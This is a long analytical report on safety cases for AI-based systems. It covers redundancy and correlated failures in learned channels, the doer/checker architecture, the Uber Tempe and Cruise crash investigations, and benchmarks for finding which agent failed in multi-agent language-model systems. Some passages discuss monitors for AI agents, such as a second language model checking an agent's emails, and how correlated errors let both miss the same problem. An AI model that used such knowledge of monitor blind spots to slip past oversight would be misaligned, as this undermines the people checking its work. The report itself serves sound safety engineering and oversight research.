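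Suppose the braking function and its monitor run on the same chip. A bug in the braking function overwrites the monitor's distance threshold in memory, so the monitor lets everything through. This is a cascading failure, and engineers have well-established defences against it. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry, describes hardware that blocks a program from writing outside its own memory. It also suggests storing a safety-related value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, so that the software can detect when the copies no longer match. Similar defences cover communication between programs and timing problems, for instance when one program takes too much processor time.

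Suppose the memory protection works perfectly, but both parts use the same radar, and the radar reports a metal bridge as a stationary car. The braking function requests full braking, and the monitor accepts the request. The parts have freedom from interference because neither has disturbed the other, but they are not independent because the same radar error caused both to fail.

The weaker property is enough when a music player shares a processor with the brake monitor. The carmaker needs to show only that the player cannot disturb the monitor, since nobody relies on the player to prevent a crash. ZVEI compares software without such a demonstration to a chain, because the integrity of the whole cannot exceed that of its weakest element. The alternative to showing this is to develop everything on the processor, including the music player, to the highest ASIL involved.

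To establish independence, engineers carry out an *analysis of dependent failures*. In the braking example, they would list everything the two parts share, such as the power supply, the clock, the radar, the compiler, and the sentence in the specification that defines "in its way". For each item, they would ask whether its failure could disable both parts and violate the safety goal, and if so, they would remove the shared item or add protection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* includes an annex with a framework for finding such dependencies. If both parts failed together in a crash, the investigator would already have a list of possible shared causes, with the engineers' reasons for dismissing each.

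### An argument about whichever parts the designer chose

This procedure does not require a radar, a monitor or a separate perception module. The example architectures in the standard are informative, so nobody has to follow them. One carmaker may use two cameras and a voter, and another may use a single computer with every program developed to level D. An inspector trained on the first car would have to learn the second from the beginning, which a common set of modules was supposed to prevent.

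Safety arguments for different cars share a form. According to ZVEI, safety requirements must be traceable, and a company shows compliance with evidence and a *safety case*, the document that argues why the product is safe enough. ZVEI advises developers to give the assessor a "clear, understandable and convincing chain of argumentation", because "verbal statements are not enough". The assessor must be independent of the development team, and a higher ASIL requires more independence. However, there is no qualification scheme for assessors, and the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

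ISO 26262 is mainly a standard for the development process. The safety case can show that someone considered a shared radar two years before the crash and judged the risk acceptable, but it can't show what the radar measured on the day of the crash.

### What a small correlation does to two learned channels

Independence is harder to argue for when both parts are trained networks. An engineer can check two circuit diagrams for a shared power supply, but two networks can have separate chips, separate code and different designs and still both fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair because such people were rare in both sets of training images. The most practical way to detect a shared weakness like this is to count how often the networks fail together.

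Suppose each of two channels fails with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their failures, with 0 for none and 1 for channels that always fail together. The probability that both fail is the product of the individual probabilities plus the covariance of the failures. Each failure is a yes-or-no event with variance $p(1-p)$, so the covariance is $r$ times that amount:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

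For $p = 0.001$, or one failure in a thousand situations, this gives:

| Correlation $r$ | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 × |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 2 × |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 11 × |
| 0.1 | 0.000101 | 101 × |
| 0.3 | 0.000301 | 301 × |

A correlation of 0.1, small in most fields, makes a joint failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the channels failed independently. When the first channel fails, the second also fails about one time in ten, rather than one in a thousand. The second channel is still worth having, because the pair fails about a tenth as often as a single channel would. But a safety case that multiplied the two probabilities would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of about a hundred.

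Independence also takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. If a channel gets through about 3,000 representative test situations without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand. To show directly, with the same confidence, that two channels fail together less than once in a million, they need about three million situations without a joint failure. Decomposition is appealing because two small tests replace one very large one, but learned channels still need the large test to show that they are independent.

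Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, reached a similar conclusion for driverless freight trains. Using the available performance data, they found that a single channel based on neural networks could not meet the tolerable hazard rate for SIL-3, one of the stricter grades in railway safety. They recommend two channels, one of which uses conventional image processing without AI. They still want a statistical test to confirm that the two fail independently. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the system uses the shorter distance.

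### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Software engineers hoped for decades that separate teams would make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program, without communicating, to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random cases, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, mostly because different people had made similar mistakes in a few difficult geometric calculations.

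In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main mistake appeared across agents and languages. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

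Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two good programs would outvote it. The worst group of three failed 419 times. At least two programs also failed together in 419 cases in each of the three programming languages, so voting seems to have removed the failures of the occasional bad program but not those caused by the common mistake.

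*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%.

Outside programming, AI models make many of the same errors too:

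- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
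- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This concerns the size of errors in predicted probabilities, so it can't go straight into the formula for pass-or-fail channels.

The closest match to that formula is in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which uses a version of it for two models with different error rates. The researchers gave true-or-false claims to 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in the models' text answers. They also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of doing this, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to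 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than their family, so a carmaker that bought its second network from a different supplier might gain less than it hoped.

None of these studies tested car perception, and in most of them the models made errors far more often than once in a thousand cases, so the correlation between two good obstacle detectors could be higher or lower. But in the example above, a correlation of only 0.001 doubles the figure calculated by assuming independence, and Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25. A safety case should therefore include measurements of how independent its learned channels are.

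Using different kinds of sensor should help, since fog that blinds a camera affects a radar less. But their weaknesses can still coincide. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) analyzes an invented but realistic system in which one sensor does badly when objects are small or partly hidden, and the other when traffic is dense or objects are far away. On a crowded street, dense traffic also hides cyclists, so both sensors would be at their weakest together.

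### Failures without a fault

The wheelchair example raises another difficulty for ISO 26262, because the standard covers malfunctions and nothing in the example has malfunctioned. Every chip works, the code matches the design, and the network does what it learned to do. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. The safety of a trained detector depends mostly on that performance.

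ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from *functional insufficiencies*, which can be in the specification or in performance. If the passing car from the previous section hits a deer because nobody listed animals among the things to check for, its specification was insufficient. If the list included a railway crossing sign but the camera couldn't resolve it from 200 metres, its performance was insufficient. ISO 21448 leaves faults to ISO 26262, so an investigator may need to know whether a part was broken or just not good enough before deciding which standard applies. Sari and Reuss propose extending the analysis of dependent failures to such technological shortcomings, so that engineers would look for shared weaknesses as well as shared power supplies.

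ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which is less than a full international standard. It states that, given the range of applications and the pace of change, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product. Instead, it helps each project build its own argument that the AI parts are safe enough. It also includes an annex on how to identify software units inside a neural network. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to write each unit to a specification and verify that it meets it, as ZVEI explains, but a network trained as a whole isn't already divided into such units.

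ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for other industries, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. In a 2023 draft, ISO/IEC explained that safety is easier to demonstrate when a model is based on a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs. Engineers often use machine learning because they don't know of such a relationship.

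These standards are still changing. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262's third edition, which covers supporting processes. Part 9, which covers decomposition, was at an earlier stage, and ISO closed comments on a working draft in March. Both drafts still exclude nominal performance from their scope. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 in July. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February, and in October it added a full international standard on the subject, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, to its work programme. DIN, the German standards body, lists a follow-up to the ISO/IEC report that will set requirements, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of its third part, a set of application examples, in April. The drafts' scope statements do not name a required set of modules either.

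### A learned doer and a simple checker

Engineers can avoid much of the correlation problem by dividing the work unequally. A complex learned part, the *doer*, proposes actions. A simple conventional part, the *checker*, blocks or replaces any action that breaks a fixed safety rule. This corresponds to the D + QM split, in which the checker carries the whole safety duty.

The doer and the checker cannot fail together more often than the better of them fails alone, however correlated their failures are. So if the checker alone is good enough for level D, the doer's errors can be frequent and strongly correlated with the checker's without breaching the safety goal. The doer must still be unable to corrupt the checker, but engineers have the memory and timing defences for that.

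The checker also gives an auditor something definite to verify. Suppose it must force the car to brake whenever the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path is less than the stopping distance

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, $d$ is 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres. If the log shows an obstacle at 45 metres and no intervention, the checker followed its rule. If it shows one at 35 metres and no intervention, the checker failed. Engineers can test such a rule exhaustively or prove that the code implements it, and an auditor can redo the sum after a crash without knowing anything about the doer.

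For the same reason, the auditor learns little about the doer. The log shows that the learned part planned to keep going at 35 metres, but not whether it failed to detect the obstacle, misjudged the distance or predicted that the obstacle would move.

The calculation also takes "the nearest obstacle in its path" as given, and finding one requires perception. A checker could use a laser scanner and treat anything solid above the road surface as an obstacle, which needs no learning. But it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust, and hard braking on a clear road was the hazard at the start of this section. To tell a bag from a child, the checker needs to recognise objects, and the best tools for that are trained networks. A checker that enforces red lights has to recognise traffic lights, and one that protects pedestrians about to step off the kerb has to predict what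 people will do. Each improvement makes the checker more useful and harder to verify, until the system has two learned channels again and needs evidence about their correlation. (Trains are an easier case than cars, because the track fixes the path the checker has to watch.)

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a machine-learning layer with a separate safety layer and lets the safety layer use information from the learned one, to gain some of the benefit of learning without giving up the safety guarantee. The paper shows that the guarantees of the earlier design, which had no such link, still hold if the functions are independent, meaning that information from one cannot carry faults into another whose correctness the system relies on. In the paper's example, lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition because neither uses the other's output, although both read the same sensors.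 An auditor would therefore have to examine each link between the layers, and a later software update that added a link could invalidate the guarantee.

The office agent from the beginning of this report can have a simple checker for one of its rules. A few lines of conventional code can block any email going outside the company without approval. The other rule, against disclosing information that could identify a customer, has no such simple checker, because checking it requires understanding the email. If the company uses a second language model for this, both models may miss the same disclosure, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the email was safe to send.

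## Have modular records helped investigators explain self-driving crashes?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system was modular, and the car recorded what each stage produced, including the class assigned to each object and the path predicted for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used these records to reconstruct the events to a tenth of a second and work out why the car did not brake.

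### From detection to impact

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the full sequence of events, and the agency's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail. The car was in the right-hand lane with a human operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the left, well away from any crosswalk.

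| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
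| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

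The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its past positions, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the history of her movement. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along her lane, parallel to the car, and it never predicted that she would cross.

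By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid her without braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency, while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, the car still could not avoid the crash within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

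Because the records fix the moment when the emergency began, an outsider can estimate the effect of that design. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking immediately, within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it would have hit her at roughly 30 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the figure is roughly 22 mph. (Both estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.)

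### Which findings needed the modules' outputs?

Suppose the NTSB had only had the raw sensor recordings and a record of steering, speed and braking.

| Finding | Where investigators saw it | Would the smaller record have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system detected Herzberg at 5.6 seconds | Object detection | Partly. The raw data would show an object there, but not that the software had registered it |
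| Her class kept changing | Classification | No |
| Each change wiped out her past positions | Path prediction, plus knowledge of Uber's design | No |
| The system recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds | Motion planning | No |
| It then held back braking for a second | Motion planning, plus knowledge of Uber's design | Only that the car did not brake hard |
| The car had been slowing down for a right turn | Motion planning | No |

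The smaller record could have seriously misled investigators. The car slowed by about 4 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because the planner had decided, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a turn at the next junction. In the smaller record, this looks like a weak reaction to a pedestrian. The forward video is also misleading because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, as if darkness had hidden her until then. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found the visibility considerably better than in the video, and the radar had detected her more than three seconds before she appears in it.

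Investigators can also replay recorded sensor data through the software. After the crash, Uber ran the data through a newer version, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. A developer could run the same test on an end-to-end learned system to see whether a new version would have braked, but that result alone would not show that the old version had been discarding Herzberg's past positions.

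### How much did the investigators depend on Uber?

The group that wrote the NTSB's automation report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the relevant events and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements. The investigators then built the timeline from the sensor systems' output.

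The investigators could check some of Uber's data independently, because Volvo's factory-installed modules had also recorded the car's motion. The NTSB found that the two sets of data agreed. But the Volvo modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg or predicted her path. The investigators therefore relied on Uber, the company they were investigating, for the most revealing part of the record. That evidence was damaging to Uber, which is some reason to trust it, but an audit would ideally not depend on a company supplying evidence against itself.

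### The cause the board named

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It did not name the software as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

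The evidence about the operator came from outside the driving modules. A camera facing her showed that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from about six seconds before impact until one second before. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

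Investigators learned about the company from documents and interviews. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and rarely checked the camera footage of its operators. About five months before the crash, it had started sending out test cars with one operator instead of two. Arizona did not require developers to apply for approval before testing. Even a well-designed module could not have recorded these facts.

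One finding about management did draw on the driving software. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, yet Uber trained its operators to watch for them, and operators said they encountered them routinely. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB could therefore conclude that Uber had failed to manage a risk it should have anticipated. Examining the software alone would have revealed the omission, but not that people at Uber already knew how common such crossings were.

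The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors made their own decisions. In March 2019, the county attorney for Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that Uber had settled quickly after the crash.

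### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The second well-documented case is a crash on 2 October 2023 involving a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of the technical one blacked out.

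Exponent traced the first collision through the Cruise car's modules. The car had correctly identified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, it had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software tracked her only intermittently. The Cruise car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact because something was occupying the space ahead, and it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

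The dragging had a separate chain of causes. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that support collision detection picked up only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software calculated her position incorrectly and classified the collision as a side impact. Its response to the side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. The resistance of her body caused the wheels to turn at different rates. The system treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car.

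Exponent could rule out a failure to recognise a person as the reason the car dragged the pedestrian. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so how it classified her made no difference to its response. The errors that mattered were in her recorded position and the map. An inspector with only video and a record of the controls would have seen that the car started again and that her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, and might reasonably have concluded that it had failed to recognise a person.

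Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise crash, and Uber's system had also reported no failures in Tempe. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the Cruise case shows the need to consider functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers, as well as defects.

Detailed records did not settle whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. That is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before impact. Exponent compares the car with a reasonable human driver, who would need at least 1.1 seconds to respond and would probably have hit her too. Koopman thinks the car had enough time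 to stop and should have treated it as a warning when a pedestrian was stranded in traffic and then struck a few feet away. Both use the same timestamps and disagree mostly about how well the car should have driven.

The investigators again depended on the company. Exponent used data from Cruise, viewed it in a tool that Cruise had developed, and spoke frequently with Cruise's engineers. It stated that it could not guarantee the source material was accurate or complete. Cruise's prediction module was also itself an end-to-end learned model, so investigators could read the paths it predicted but not the reasons for them. The public has even less information, because most of the passages on how the software interpreted the collision are blacked out in the published report.

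Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to establish what Cruise had told regulators. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video at those meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise had records of its car's behaviour to the hundredth of a second, but the lawyers could not conclusively determine which video the company had shown the department.

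The reports were also narrower in scope than the NTSB's. Exponent did not review Cruise's safety culture, and Quinn Emanuel left assessing the cars' safety to others. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in a 2024 commentary that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The Tempe investigation covered management and state oversight because the NTSB had the authority to investigate both. Better records from the Cruise car would not have given Cruise's consultants the same remit.

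### Crashes involving Tesla's end-to-end software

Tesla is a natural comparison because it moved the city driving of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to an end-to-end neural network with version 12. Regulators' 2025 documents on Tesla are much less informative about individual crashes than the reports on Tempe and San Francisco.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. Its opening document cites six reports of cars that entered a junction against a red light and crashed. It also cites complaints that cars ran red lights or displayed the wrong signal on the screen. The displayed signal might help an investigator tell whether a car misread the light or read it correctly and drove on, but only if the display reflected the information the network used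 to drive.

This document set out the grounds for an investigation, so it is not comparable to a finished root-cause analysis. It does not show that the end-to-end design prevented anyone from finding a cause. Unlike the NTSB in Tempe, NHTSA looks for safety defects across a whole fleet, and it can establish that cars repeatedly run red lights without identifying which internal calculation went wrong.

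Late reporting was another obstacle. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted months after the events, although the rules required them within days. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection. NHTSA would have faced the same delay even if the cars' software had been modular.

Tesla crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018 offer a partial comparison. Both involved Tesla's earlier driver-assistance software, before the end-to-end version. In both cases, the NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause. As in Tempe, investigators could reach such a finding largely from evidence about the driver.

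### What can so few cases support?

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes show that outputs from separate modules can help investigators find specific causes that would have been missing or unclear in video and control records. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. They also don't establish that investigators would have failed with an end-to-end system, because this section has no comparable reconstruction of a Tesla crash.

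Even a few more Tesla cases would not isolate the effect of modular design on what investigators learned, because other differences between the cases could also explain it. Uber and Cruise used lidar, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Uber gave extensive data to the NTSB, which can issue subpoenas. Cruise, whose permit was suspended at the time, opened its systems to Exponent, a consultant it was paying that had no legal powers of its own.

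Neither case tests a common reference architecture, because Uber and Cruise each built their own system. Investigators could still follow the evidence from perception through prediction to planning, but they needed help with the rules inside those modules, such as Uber's decision to discard an object's past positions when the system reclassified it. A standard requiring every car to have a prediction module would not by itself have revealed that rule. Uber would also have had to document it and give investigators the documentation.

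## When an agent is built from several language models, can anyone tell which part failed?

In Tempe, investigators could follow an error from one module to the next because each module recorded its output in a fixed form. Many language-model agents also consist of named parts. A planner divides up the task, other models search the web, run code or read files, and a checker reviews the result. People find it hard to tell which part failed, and software does worse, even though the parts send each other messages in ordinary language and an auditor can read the whole exchange.

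Researchers call a system built from several language models a *multi-agent system* and each part an agent. They have turned failure attribution, or finding which part failed, into a test with right and wrong answers. The test-taker, usually another language model, receives the full transcript of a failed run, with each message's number and author. It must identify the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the message where the run went wrong.

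### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the test along with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed attempts at questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of real-world research tasks for AI assistants. The attempts came from 127 systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles teams automatically, built 126 of these systems, which produced one log each, of at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and run to as many as 130 steps.

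Three experts divided up the logs. For each failure, they named one agent and one step and gave a reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, discussed those cases until they all agreed, and then checked each other's work. The work took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. If an agent had found nothing on a website, for example, the expert had to visit the site to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

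The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways. In the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, it reads one message at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake. In *binary search*, it picks the half of the log it judges to contain the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

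| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

These figures are averages across short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the question. The best results for naming the agent (53.5%) and locating the step (14.2%) come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o name the agent, but with this method it located the step less often than a random guess would. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

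The verdicts were more useful when combined. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. That result could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but not an auditor investigating a single harmful email.

### Which step counts as decisive?

A score of 14.2% means that a model agreed with the experts' label 14.2% of the time, so the meaning of the label matters. For Zhang and colleagues, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ replaced by the right action, and with everything after it adjusted to be correct as well. The mistake is decisive if

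$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This can be called the first-error rule.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule in their benchmark, TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

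They take the agents' duties into account when applying this point-of-no-return rule. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it.

Suppose a system must calculate how many clinics a town has per 10,000 residents. The town has 12 clinics and, according to the latest census, 60,000 residents, so the right answer is 2.0.

| Step | Agent | Action |
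|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides up the task |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds the latest census and an old web page |
| 3 | Planner | Picks the old web page |
| 4 | Reader | Copies the population given there, 48,000 |
| 5 | Calculator | Divides 12 by 4.8 and gets 2.5 |
| 6 | Writer | Drafts the answer "2.5" |
| 7 | Checker | Approves the draft |
| 8 | Writer | Sends the answer |

Correcting step 3 would have led to 2.0. Correcting step 7 would have worked too, because the checker would have sent the draft back. Under the first-error rule, the decisive step is the earlier one, step 3, and the planner is responsible. Under the point-of-no-return rule, the decisive step is 7 and the checker is responsible, because a competent checker could still have saved the run after step 3. Two auditors could therefore read the same complete log correctly and name different agents.

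If the system had no checker, the planner would be at fault under the point-of-no-return rule, even though it would have done the same thing. Fault also depends on the checker's written duties. If the checker was only supposed to check the arithmetic, it did its job correctly, since 12 divided by 4.8 is 2.5, and the planner is again at fault. A reference architecture would help because it states each part's duties in advance.

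*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) combines the two ideas. It defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which either the error entered the run or an agent responsible for stopping it irretrievably missed the chance. In the clinic example, this is again step 3. The checker's step would be decisive if the error had come from outside, such as from a misprint in the census that the checker was supposed to notice.

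Many agent failures have no single step that made success impossible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 596 failures in simulated airline and retail tasks. At each step, software tested whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the required result. Success became impossible during the run in only 66 failures, which included 36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the retail failures. In the other 530, the right actions could still have produced the required result when the run ended. For example, an agent might fail because it never issued a refund, even though it still could have.

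Even with an agreed rule, experts don't always choose the same step. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 for agreement on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the marked steps were marked by just one expert. Some of the disagreement was about strategy, since one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted writing code first.

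In and colleagues conclude that a single root cause is often a false assumption, and that language models appeared to perform poorly on Who&When because of how the benchmark was built. Their data support only part of this. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had no common rule for what counted, so some may have listed more minor faults than others. The higher agreement in TraceElephant suggests that a clear rule removes much of the disagreement, but it can't show that following the rule leads experts to the right step.

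### Better methods on the same logs

By late 2026, scores on Who&When had risen substantially. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o but gave it a more structured task. The model works backwards from the wrong answer through the messages that fed into it, noting where an error entered, where an agent passed it on and where one corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed.

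In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) focus on the handoffs between steps. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. An auditor who knew only that the answer depended on the program's output might have suspected the program. In their tests, a map of which steps depended on which gave mixed results by itself. Also checking how each agent had used what it received raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over the map alone.

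Newer models also do well without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from OpenAI and Anthropic by asking them to find the error. The table gives each result as agent accuracy followed by step accuracy.

| Source and model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, best of three methods | 51.1% / 16.6% | 53.4% / 8.8% |
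| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% |
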